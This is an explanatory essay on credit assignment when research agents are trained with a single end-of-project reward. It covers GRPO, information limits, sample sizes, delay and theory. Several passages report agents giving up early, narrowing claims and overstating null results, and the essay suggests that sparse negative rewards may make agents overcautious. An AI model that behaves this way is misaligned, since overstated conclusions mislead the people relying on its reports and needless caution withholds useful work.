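# Credit assignment for outcome rewards in long research projects where most experiments fail

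## A research project as a series of decisions with one reward at the end

Credit assignment is the reinforcement learning problem of working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded a high reward. A chess game produces a result after a few dozen moves, but a research project can take months. Most projects end in disappointing results, and success is partly outside anyone's control because sometimes the effect the researchers were looking for does not exist.

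The problem has become practical because AI companies now give research work to agents, which are language models that run code and use tools over many steps. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Agents still rarely did high-level planning, and people set the priorities. One obvious way to train an agent to plan and set priorities is to let it run whole projects and give it an outcome reward, a single score for each project's final result.

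### Decisions, investigations and value

*Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) describes a research project as a series of decisions, which suits this kind of training. An investigation is a bounded piece of work within the project, such as an experiment and its analysis. A research decision is a choice of what to investigate next or when to stop. Everything inside an investigation (the code, the tool calls, the rerun after a crash) counts as a consequence of the decision that launched it, so a project with many thousands of small actions has perhaps a dozen decisions.

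The agent comes to decision $t$ with a record of the current state of the work, the evidence, and the remaining budget. This record soon becomes too long for a language model to read at once, so the agent sees an observation $o_t$ drawn from it. The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing the next action, and $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability of choosing action $a_t$ given $o_t$. Here the policy is usually a language model, and the action is text containing some reasoning, followed by either instructions for the next investigation or a decision to stop. If the agent continues, the investigation runs, its results are added to the record, and the agent moves to decision $t+1$. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions.

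Write $r_t$ for the reward that follows decision $t$, and $T$ for the last decision. The return is the total reward still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

With an outcome reward, every term before the last is zero, and the last is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. $G_t$ therefore equals that last term at every decision in the project, whatever the agent did at step $t$. Many research settings also offer a proxy reward, an easily obtained measurement that stands in for the final evaluation while the project is under way, but the pure outcome-reward case has none.

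The value of a point in a project is the return to expect from there if the current policy carries on:

$$V^{\pi}(o_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid o_t\,]$$

For a reward of 1 or 0, the value of a point in the project is the probability that the current policy will succeed from there. Samanta and colleagues point out that this is different from the best result attainable from that point, so a promising half-finished project has a low value if the current policy is unlikely to complete it successfully.

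To compare actions one more quantity is necessary: $Q(o_t, a_t)$, the expected return after taking a particular action. The advantage of the action is the difference between the two, in the notation that Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, uses for a survey of credit assignment in language models:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = Q(o_t, a_t) - V(o_t)$$

A positive advantage means the action does better than the policy's usual behaviour at that point. It is less clear whether "deserving credit" should mean the same thing.

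### A six-month project

Suppose a six-month project consists of 12 two-week investigations, and the current policy succeeds at it 5% of the time. The first two investigations have produced a promising lead. At the third decision, the policy runs a control experiment to check the lead half the time, and otherwise follows the lead without the control.

The lead has a 50% chance of being real. Following a real lead succeeds 8% of the time, because the project can still fail in the remaining months. Following a false lead never succeeds. If the control shows that the lead is false, the team switches to a different direction, which succeeds 4% of the time. For simplicity, the control is always accurate, and the percentages already account for the time it takes.

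| At the third decision | Success if the lead is real | Success if the lead is false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the control | 8% | 4% (after switching) | 6% |
| Skip the control | 8% | 0% | 4% |

The two states of the lead are equally likely, so each overall figure is the average of its row. The policy picks each row half the time, so the value before the decision is $V = 0.05$. The advantage of running the control is $0.06 - 0.05 = +0.01$, and the advantage of skipping it is $-0.01$. These advantages are small in absolute terms, but a team that always ran the control would succeed 50% more often than a team that never did. Few single decisions in a real project make that much difference.

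Out of 1,000 such projects, the agent runs the control in 500, of which 30 succeed and 470 fail. It skips the control in the other 500, of which 20 succeed and 480 fail. The people training the agent see only the trajectories and the 50 successes, not the table above.

### One update to the policy

Policy-gradient methods turn those trajectories into changes in the policy. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters. After a project ends, the simplest version of the rule is

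$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b)\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at step $t$ more likely. The bracket sets how far to move and whether to make the action more or less likely, and the learning rate $\alpha$ scales the whole step. Subtracting the baseline $b$ from the return means that the update reinforces a project's actions if it does better than expected and discourages them if it does worse. The natural baseline is the value, and a model trained to estimate value is a critic.

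We can work through the third decision by hand. Suppose the agent runs the control with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a single parameter that starts at 0, so the probability starts at one half. The gradient term is then $+0.5$ if the agent ran the control and $-0.5$ if it did not. With a baseline of 0.05 and a learning rate of 1, a single project can change $\theta$ in one of four ways.

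| What happened | Share of projects | Return minus baseline | Change in θ | New probability of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, success | 3% | +0.95 | +0.475 | 61.7% |
| Control, failure | 47% | −0.05 | −0.025 | 49.4% |
| No control, success | 2% | +0.95 | −0.475 | 38.3% |
| No control, failure | 48% | −0.05 | +0.025 | 50.6% |

Weighting each change by its share gives an average of $+0.005$, which is exactly the slope of the success rate with respect to $\theta$, so the rule is right on average. Yet although running the control is the better choice, 94% of the projects that run it end with an update against it. The average is correct only because the rare successes come slightly more often from projects that run the control, and a single late reward provides very little evidence of that difference.

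As long as the baseline does not depend on the action being judged, it changes how widely the updates are spread around their average but not the average itself. With $b = 0$, the failed projects would produce no update, the successes would produce changes of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the average would still be $+0.005$.

### The same credit for every action

A critic for long projects is hard to build, since it must estimate how an unfinished project will turn out. Group-relative training, usually under the name GRPO (group relative policy optimization), does without one. The trainer runs a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

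$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The formula has no subscript $t$, so this one number multiplies the gradient term of every action in attempt $i$. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories, and notes that REINFORCE, the older policy-gradient method, also spreads credit uniformly when it uses the final reward of the whole episode.

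Suppose 20 copies of the agent attempt the six-month project and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so every action in the successful attempt scores about $+4.4$ and every action in the other 19 scores about $-0.23$. If the agent ran the control in a failed attempt, found that the lead was false and saved four months, the control scores $-0.23$, the same as whatever mistake made the project fail in month five. If the agent wasted two weeks in the successful attempt, the actions in those weeks score $+4.4$. There is also a 40% chance that the agent skipped the control in the successful attempt.

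Uniform credit is still sound in principle. Over enough groups, actions that occur more often in successes become more likely and the others less likely, by the same averaging as in the one-parameter example. But long projects leave a lot of noise to average out. Zhang reports that current agent training involves 10 to more than 100 turns per trajectory, often with 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and argues that credit for the whole episode becomes less informative as trajectories lengthen over that range. A six-month project would be far longer, and a group of 20 attempts at it would use ten years of project time in total, even if they all ran in parallel.

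### How often projects fail

A success rate of 5% is close to the record in drug development, where companies have counted their failures for decades. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, each one a drug paired with a disease. A drug entering Phase I, the first stage of human trials, had a 6.7% chance of reaching approval. That figure is the product of the success rates at each stage, which were 47.3% at Phase I, 28.0% at Phase II, 55.0% at Phase III and 91.8% at regulatory review. The overall chance was 4.7% for cancer drugs and 19.1% for blood-disease drugs.

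Drug failure rates have been high for decades. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled 25 publications and found average failure rates of 89.7% for the 1960s and 90.8% for the 2010s, with a dip to 79.5% in the 1980s. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, which gives them a stake in why drugs fail, but their failure rate is close to Chancellor's. They attribute about 77% of failures to biology (the drug did not work, or was not safe) and most of the rest to commercial and strategic choices, but an outcome reward would be zero in either case.

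The reward would also be zero for a project that someone was right to stop. The pass rate at Phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes much of this fall to companies testing for signs of efficacy earlier and dropping weak candidates before the expensive trials, so some of the extra failures reflect good judgement. Drug programmes take around ten years and end with a regulator's decision, which makes them only a loose guide to a six-month project, but they show that a mature field with a great deal of money at stake can operate with a success rate below 10%.

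There is no comparable base rate for AI agents, and the figures that exist go out of date quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks. In October 2026, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. By these estimates, agents still fail more often than they succeed, even on tasks that fit within a working day, but the gap is narrowing.

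Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe a much longer run in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They gave one agent about ten weeks to improve the design of an image-recognition network. It tested roughly 100 hypotheses one at a time, keeping a change if it beat the best design so far and reverting it otherwise. It kept 36% of its changes in the first phase, 38% after the researchers gave it access to the literature, 32% on a harder dataset, and 12% on ImageNet, the largest dataset. One early change supplied about 80% of the total gain on the first dataset. These results come from a single run, and credit assignment was easier than the run's length might suggest because each experiment received its own score, typically within hours.

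Even so, the agent handled failure badly. After a bold idea failed, it made only small adjustments for several turns and didn't try another bold idea until the researchers prompted it. Late in the run, it kept writing in its notes that it needed a completely different family of designs, but then proposed another variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this caution on the keep-or-revert rule, which favours small, safe improvements, and the rest on the agent.

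### Two attempts at open-ended research

The best evidence on whole projects with a verdict at the end comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how controllable they are. The other was how to detect when data have drifted from what a model for tabular data expects. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, 3,000 dollars of model usage and separate credit for computing hardware. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

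They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was not the problem, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments with almost no help. The reviewers also found the initial hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first ideas.

Things went wrong when those hypotheses failed. In the data-drift project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first 14 hours, using small experiments on artificial data. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion that one of the original authors called "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Another reviewer observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded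 each one." Both agents sought AI reviews of their drafts, and their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, although both had the tools to do so and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two projects are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The instructions also required a paper and gave no option to report failure, which may have pushed the data-drift agent towards its negative result. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated that project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, most of the same faults appeared again. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

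Larger studies of shorter work found similar failures. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs on 100 research tasks, averaging 92 steps each. They found that agents in all eight combinations of model and software failed to check their output against their evidence, revise it, or question the path they had taken. The researchers are less confident in their labels for these failures than in labels they can verify from a code file. Dishonesty seems to be a smaller problem. In a 12-week experiment with 936 agent-run studies, described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, agents commonly acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones, but frequently overstated what a null result meant when evaluation relied only on the paper's text. The data-drift agent likewise reported its failures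 openly but concluded far too much from them.

That agent also found the missing directory that was making four rented machines crash repeatedly. When a late replication seemed to overturn its main finding, it checked the statistics and caught an error. Group-relative training with a reward for acceptance would have given this careful work the same score as the decision to give up on six approaches in 14 hours.

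## Why a single late reward teaches little when most projects fail

The reward in the six-month project is sparse, because 95% of projects score zero, and late, because the score arrives six months after the first decision. Either can occur without the other. A coding problem that a model solves one time in twenty gives a sparse reward within minutes, while a six-month project that succeeded half the time would give a late reward that was not sparse. Spending money on more attempts helps with sparsity but much less with lateness.

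### How much one result can reveal

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a pass-or-fail result can teach. If success has probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The maximum is one bit, at $p = 0.5$. At 5% it is 0.29 bits. A success would carry 4.3 bits, but 19 times out of 20 the result is a failure, which everyone expected and which carries only 0.07.

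Those 0.29 bits also have to cover everything that affected the outcome, including the other 11 decisions and plain luck. To find the part that concerns the control experiment at the third decision, compare the uncertainty about the result before and after learning whether the agent ran the control:

$$H(0.05) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.06) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.04) \approx 0.0015 \text{ bits}$$

This is about half a percent of an already small amount. At that rate, it takes roughly 650 projects to accumulate one bit of information about the decision.

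A standard sample-size calculation gives a similar picture. Suppose someone wants to establish that projects with the control succeed more often (6% against 4%), with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of projects necessary in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.06 \times 0.94 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.06 - 0.04)^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

The two arms together need 3,720 projects, or 1,860 years of project time. If the success rates were 60% and 40%, which is the same ratio, about 95 projects per arm would be enough. The rarity of success therefore multiplies the number of projects needed by about 20. The control is also an unusually important decision, and a decision with half its effect would need about 7,450 projects per arm.

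This somewhat overstates the difficulty for reinforcement learning, which doesn't require statistical confidence before each update. It adjusts the policy slightly after each batch of projects and relies on the errors to cancel out. The same projects can also inform all 12 decisions at once, if the agent varies the decisions independently. But the updates are still noisy. In the one-parameter example, the average change in $\theta$ was $+0.005$, and the standard deviation of the changes was about 0.109, or about 22 times as large. The trainer would have to average about 475 projects before the signal was as large as the noise.

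### When every attempt in a group fails

Group-relative training has a worse problem because it learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all the attempts fail, each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this from the policy gradient in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They see some benefit in it, since training automatically concentrates on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, but it also means that the model learns nothing from tasks beyond that edge.

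*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that all $G$ attempts in a group fail as $(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

| Success rate | All 8 attempts fail | All 20 attempts fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | about 0% | 5 |
| 5% | 66% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 82% | 299 |
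| 0.25% | 98% | 95% | 1,197 |

At a 5% success rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight projects have no successes and so contribute nothing to learning, although each group uses four years of project time. A group large enough to be reasonably sure of at least one success would use nearly 30 years.

The last row of the table shows what can happen as projects get longer. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) models a task as a set of steps that each succeed independently with a fixed probability, where the final reward depends on all of them. If the six-month project consisted of 12 such steps, each an investigation, a 5% success rate would mean that each investigation had a 78% chance of success. A year-long project with 24 investigations of the same reliability would succeed 0.25% of the time. Real projects are more forgiving because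 a team can recover from a failed investigation, but they also become less likely to succeed as they get longer.

Average success rates can also understate the problem. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, scored zero on 83% of attempts while learning to solve short programming problems, and that 74% of groups gave no learning signal. If every problem had been equally hard, all the attempts in a group of four or more would have received the same score less than half the time. With groups of that size, the failures must therefore have clustered on problems that the model could hardly ever solve. Failures in research projects probably cluster too. If half the projects were impossible and the other half succeeded 10% of the time, the average success rate would still be 5%, but all eight attempts would fail in 72% of groups of eight.

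A critic could still assign some credit within such a group if it could judge unfinished projects. Without a critic, the trainer depends on the groups that contain a success, and even there most updates are negative. *HPO* (2026) describes this imbalance and gives the negative updates less weight. A negative update makes the actions in a failed project less likely without showing what the agent should have done instead. This may make the agent too cautious. Zhang cites a system called RAGEN, in which agents with sparse feedback converged on repetitive, safe behaviour, but treats this as one study's finding rather than a general law.

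Adding attempts to a group helps only to a limited extent. When Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, the gradients from a group pointed in only about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight attempts. The model still learned faster with larger groups because they gave better estimates of those directions.

### More decisions, more noise

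Suppose the policy has a separate parameter for each of the 12 decisions and chooses between two options at each one with equal probability. The final reward multiplies the gradient term for every decision, relevant or not, so each parameter receives updates with a variance of about 0.012. The total variance is about 0.14, 12 times that of a single decision. If only the third decision affects the outcome, the useful part of the update is no larger than it would be if that were the only decision. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the way this noise accumulates to a random walk, in which each extra step adds to the spread.

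Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove a general version. For an outcome reward between 0 and 1 and a project with $H$ actions, the variance $V$ of the simplest gradient estimate satisfies

$$V \le C H$$

where $C$ is a limit on the average squared size of the gradient term for any one action. The limit therefore grows in proportion to the number of actions. Their estimate has no baseline, but a baseline does little when success is rare. Subtracting the success rate from the reward changes its mean square from $p$ to $p(1-p)$. That halves the noise when projects succeed half the time, but removes only 5% of it when they succeed 5% of the time.

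The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual noise may grow more slowly. The signal can also grow if the added decisions matter, as it did in the simulated control tasks that Wei and colleagues studied. Zhang likewise warns that no universal multiplier relates a task's length to its gradient variance, which also depends on the baseline and on how the gradient terms for different actions are correlated.

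Experiments suggest that longer tasks need more attempts per update. Wei and colleagues trained small networks to swing up a simulated pendulum, with a reward only at the end, and compared group-relative training with a method that relied heavily on a critic. When each attempt lasted 5 actions, group-relative training was ahead with as few as 4 attempts per update. It needed 256 to take the lead at 25 actions, and 65,536 at 200 actions. The pattern was less regular for a simulated running robot. Each simulated attempt takes moments, so running 65,536 of them is feasible, but running that many six-month projects is not.

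### The six-month wait

Suppose the trainer can run all 3,720 projects from the sample-size calculation at the same time. They still take six months, and at the end the trainer can make one well-informed update. The next batch has to start from the updated policy, so the trainer can make only two updates a year. Wei and colleagues used 200 updates to train a language-model agent on computer-terminal tasks, and 800 for maths problems. At that rate, 200 updates would take a century. Training would still take five years if it needed only ten updates, which can be enough for strong gains according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on why this kind of training succeeds.

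The updates must be sequential because the right choice at one decision depends on how the policy handles the others. In the running example, the control helps only because the team can switch direction after a false lead. If later training raised the new direction's success rate from 4% to 8%, the control would raise the project's chance of success by four percentage points instead of two. Running more projects in parallel under the old policy would not reveal this change.

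The trainer could instead start new projects every week and update the policy as each set finishes. After the first six months, there would be an update every week. But each one would score decisions made by a policy that was 26 updates out of date. The usual correction, importance weighting, multiplies each result by the relative probability that the new policy would have acted in the same way:

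$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

If the new policy is 20% more likely to make each of the 12 choices in a project, that project's weight is 8.9. If it is 20% less likely, the weight is 0.07. For a language model, the weight is a product over tokens, so a 1% increase in the probability of each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000. A few projects can then dominate the update. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a source of high variance and instability for long outputs, and proposes weight limits that adapt to length. Limiting the weights reduces the noise but makes the correction inexact.

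Language models seem to learn poorly from stale data. Older Atari-playing systems learned from recordings of play by much earlier versions of themselves, but *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes language-model training that becomes unstable because of tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the model. The essay suggests that a heavily trained model is already so finely tuned that almost any systematic error makes it worse, though it labels this explanation speculative. A six-month delay is very large by comparison. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on its four-to-eight-hour research tasks nearly tripled between March and October 2026, so a six-month project that began in March would have produced its reward when the agent that started it was nearly obsolete.

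Delay also causes a problem if training uses discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each unit of time before it arrives. Discounting is common in reinforcement learning because it reduces the noise from distant events. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a success after 182 days is worth $0.99^{182} = 0.16$ at the start of the project. A six-month project with a 5% chance of success then has a discounted value of 0.008, while a one-month project with a 2% chance has a value of about 0.015. This would teach the agent to prefer short projects even when they are less likely to succeed.

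Discounting per decision shrinks the reward less, since $0.99^{12}$ is 0.89, and group-relative training generally uses no discount. Either choice largely removes the bias towards quick projects, but the reward still arrives just as late.

### Partial success that the reward hides

A failed project can contain a good deal of successful work. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) measures how often this happens in six experimental campaigns in biology, chemistry and materials science. An agent chooses a batch of designs to test, such as alloys or enzyme variants, and uses the measurements to choose the next batch. After three or four rounds, it submits a model that predicts how well untested designs will perform. To succeed, it must pass both a discovery gate, which requires finding enough good designs, and a learning gate, which requires its model to rank unseen designs accurately.

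Ten combinations of model and software each attempted every campaign three times. Of the 180 trials, 51 passed both gates. Among the other 129 trials, 29 failed only the discovery gate, 34 failed only the learning gate, and 66 failed both. Nearly half of the unsuccessful trials had therefore passed one gate, but a reward of 1 or 0 would have given them the same 0 as the trials that passed neither.

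The failures also had different causes. In the campaign to find catalysts for making propylene, the agent found enough good designs but submitted a poor model in 19 of the 24 unsuccessful trials. In the biosensor campaign, it had an adequate model but too few good designs in 14 of the 23 unsuccessful trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the learning gate in 11 of its 18 trials and the discovery gate in 5. GPT-5.6 Luna passed the learning gate in 6 and the discovery gate in 11. The two agents need different training, which an overall success rate would not show.

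At the observed frequencies, the pass-or-fail result carries at most 0.86 bits of information per trial, and the results of the two gates together carry 1.92 bits. Some of the relevant evidence also appeared long before the end. In the biosensor campaign, successful trials averaged a 70% hit rate in the first round, while unsuccessful trials reached that average only in the last round.

Wen and Liu evaluated agents but did not train them, so they have not shown that separate rewards for the two gates would produce better researchers. Their campaigns are also much easier to score than a six-month project. Each had an eight-hour limit, and five of the six returned recorded measurements immediately. In open-ended research, someone would first have to decide what the gates were.

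### One bit per episode

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord bases a general argument about AI progress on how little information reinforcement learning provides. During pre-training, a language model learns by predicting the next token in existing text. Each token can supply up to 16 bits early on, and Ord estimates about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may generate 10,000 tokens for at most one bit, or a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour or two. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning supplies between a thousand and a million times less information than pre-training for the same amount of computing.

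The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. Ord quotes Steve Newman on training with projects that each last a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." One bit is the most an episode can provide, and that requires a success rate of 50%. The running example is slower, at 0.29 bits every six months, or one bit every 21 months for each project under way.

Reinforcement learning has succeeded since 2024 despite this shortage of information. Ord acknowledges that the figures are upper bounds, that graded scores could supply more than one bit, and that a bit about success is worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. To explain the success, Ord guesses that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth and that the shortage shows up as a lack of breadth.

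*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* defends the method more strongly. It accepts that an outcome reward carries few bits, but argues that those bits are specifically about success at the task, while nearly all the bits in pre-training are about something else. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token supplies far more information from the same data, yet works less well than reinforcement learning. On this view, training with rewards makes a small but very precise change to an already capable model.

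This answer works well for tasks that a model can attempt many thousands of times. It works less well for the six-month project, where the reward measures the outcome of the whole project but provides only 0.0015 bits of information about the control. The essay also agrees with Ord's side that the model must already succeed at a reasonable rate, and that earlier training has to get it there.

Ord makes a related argument about costs, estimating that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI disputes this argument in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which argues that the estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Falling costs would make larger groups affordable but would not shorten a two-week laboratory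 experiment.

### Are final rewards inherently worse?

A better algorithm might learn more from final rewards, so the weaknesses of group-relative training do not prove that these rewards contain too little information. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from only the total reward at the end is almost as efficient as learning from a separate reward at every step.

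They consider a fixed collection of $n$ trajectories with $H$ steps each, in which every step earns some reward but the learner sees only the total. The learner searches for a per-step reward function whose sums best match the observed totals, uses it to fill in the missing rewards, and then applies any ordinary algorithm. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only the total. It is possible if there are enough receipts and the baskets differ. The error in the estimated performance of a policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

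$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ compares the policy of interest with the one that collected the data. It is the largest ratio between how often each of them reaches a given state and takes a given action there. The error grows as a power of the number of steps, whereas the usual assumption had been that it could grow exponentially. Jia and colleagues infer that any advantage of step-by-step feedback in practice probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms.

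Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the result to a learner that gathers its own data in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. With good coverage, the learner needs at most about $H$ times as many episodes as it would with per-step rewards. They also find that it cannot safely fit the per-step rewards first and explore afterwards, because a wrong early guess can keep it from ever collecting the data that would correct the mistake. Ren and Xie (2026) show that the extra factor of $H$ is unavoidable for fixed data in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*

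How far these results apply to research depends first on coverage. With 12 yes-or-no decisions, a policy that chooses at random produces any particular sequence once in 4,096 projects on average. The coverage coefficient can still be as low as 2 if many sequences lead to the same states. But the full state of a research project includes the record of everything the agent has done, so different histories lead to different states, and coverage of states is no better than coverage of whole sequences. A coarser description, such as "promising lead, unchecked, ten investigations left", would let different histories count as the same state, but the guarantee would then depend on whether that description preserves everything that affects success.

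The theorems are also limited because they compare a final total with the individual rewards that make it up. When a project's only reward comes at the end, all the earlier rewards are zero, so seeing them would add nothing. The equivalence holds, but it doesn't help in deciding whether the control was a good idea.

Success in research is also often closer to a product of the stages' results than a sum. Ren and Xie study objectives that require every stage to succeed, just as *Autonomous Science Bench* requires passing both of its gates. They prove that with such an objective and $H$ stages, any method that learns from fixed data may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even if the data has good coverage and the project unfolds without randomness. For 12 stages, $2^H$ is 4,096, and for 24 it is nearly 17 million.

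Learning from a single late reward can be hard even in short projects. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with just two steps, in which $d$ numbers describe the reward function. A learner that sees a reward after each step can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but if it sees only the total reward, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially in $d$.

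These exponential results are for worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real research resembles them. The favourable results show that uniform credit wastes information when the same kinds of decision recur in different combinations across many projects. They are much less encouraging about a decision that arises only once, in a project unlike any other.

### Whether training could start at all

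Research judgement is hard to score directly, so some people hope that AIs will learn it from long projects. An AI that learns to prove lemmas from a list does not have to learn which lemmas are worth proving, because whoever wrote the list has already chosen them. If the AI has to prove a theorem that takes months of exploration, it can succeed only by learning which intermediate results are useful. On this argument, rewarding the final proof is enough, because reaching it requires good judgement.

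Sceptics argue that an agent needs successes to improve its judgement, but an agent with poor judgement will almost never complete such a proof. One success might take a million attempts, so training would never get going. Some also doubt that rewards can create abilities that the model does not already have in some form.

One reply is that even a weak model will sometimes succeed if it gets enough attempts. Very small language models solve a surprising share of competition maths problems when given 10,000 attempts at each. That works for maths problems, where an attempt takes minutes or less, but 10,000 attempts at a six-month project would take 5,000 years of project time. Lengthening the tasks gradually is more practical. If trainers start with one-day tasks and double the length every six months, they reach six-month projects after about seven doublings, or three and a half years.

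Current agents succeed often enough for such a curriculum to start. In Wen and Liu's trials, GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of campaigns that would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. There is very little evidence for projects of about a week. Kirgis and colleagues ran two six-day projects and both ended in rejection, but two failures are statistically compatible with any success rate up to 78%.

It is less certain that the curriculum would keep working. If a longer project is a chain of stages that must all succeed, doubling its length squares the success rate, so 72% would fall to 52%, then 27%, then 7% with successive doublings. Training at each length would have to make the agent more reliable before the next doubling. The agent would also have to learn habits in shorter projects that help only in longer ones. For example, a two-week control experiment that prevents four months of wasted work is a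 good decision in a six-month project, but it would take up most of a three-week project, where an outcome reward would teach the agent to skip it.

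## What it means for one decision to deserve credit

Whether a control experiment deserves credit depends on what the team would have done instead, and on what the team does with the result.

### Credit as a comparison

The credit for a decision is the expected result after making it, minus the expected result after a stated alternative, from the same situation and with the same continuation. If $a$ is the action taken and $a'$ is the alternative,

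$$C(a, a') = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid o_t, a, \rho\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid o_t, a', \rho\,]$$

where $\rho$ stands for everything that stays the same afterwards: the policy that carries on, the deadline, and the way someone scores the final result. Zhang defines credit in this form, allows the alternative to be a random draw from a stated set of options, and points out that each choice of alternative or continuation defines a different quantity. The control experiment in the six-month project has at least three different credits:

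| Alternative to running the control | Credit for running it |
|---|---|
| Skip the control and follow the lead | 6% − 4% = 2 points |
| Do what the current policy usually does | 6% − 5% = 1 point |
| Stop the project | 6% − 0% = 6 points |

Policy-gradient training needs the advantage, which compares a decision with the policy's usual behaviour. A lab manager deciding whether to make controls compulsory would want the two-point figure. Credit depends just as much on what the team does after the decision. If the team followed the lead whatever the control showed, projects would succeed 4% of the time with or without the control, and it would deserve no credit.

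Several other quantities are easy to mistake for credit, such as the change in the predicted chance of success. When the control shows that the lead is real, the prediction rises from 5% to 8%, but the control didn't improve the project's chances, which would have been 8% without it too.

Information gain is a different measure. The control settles a question with even odds, so it yields one bit of information about the lead whatever it finds, even if the team has no other direction to switch to and the information is therefore useless. Zhang's IGPO method instead scores each step by how much it raises the logarithm of the predicted chance of success. That is closer to what matters, but a step still scores higher when its result is encouraging.

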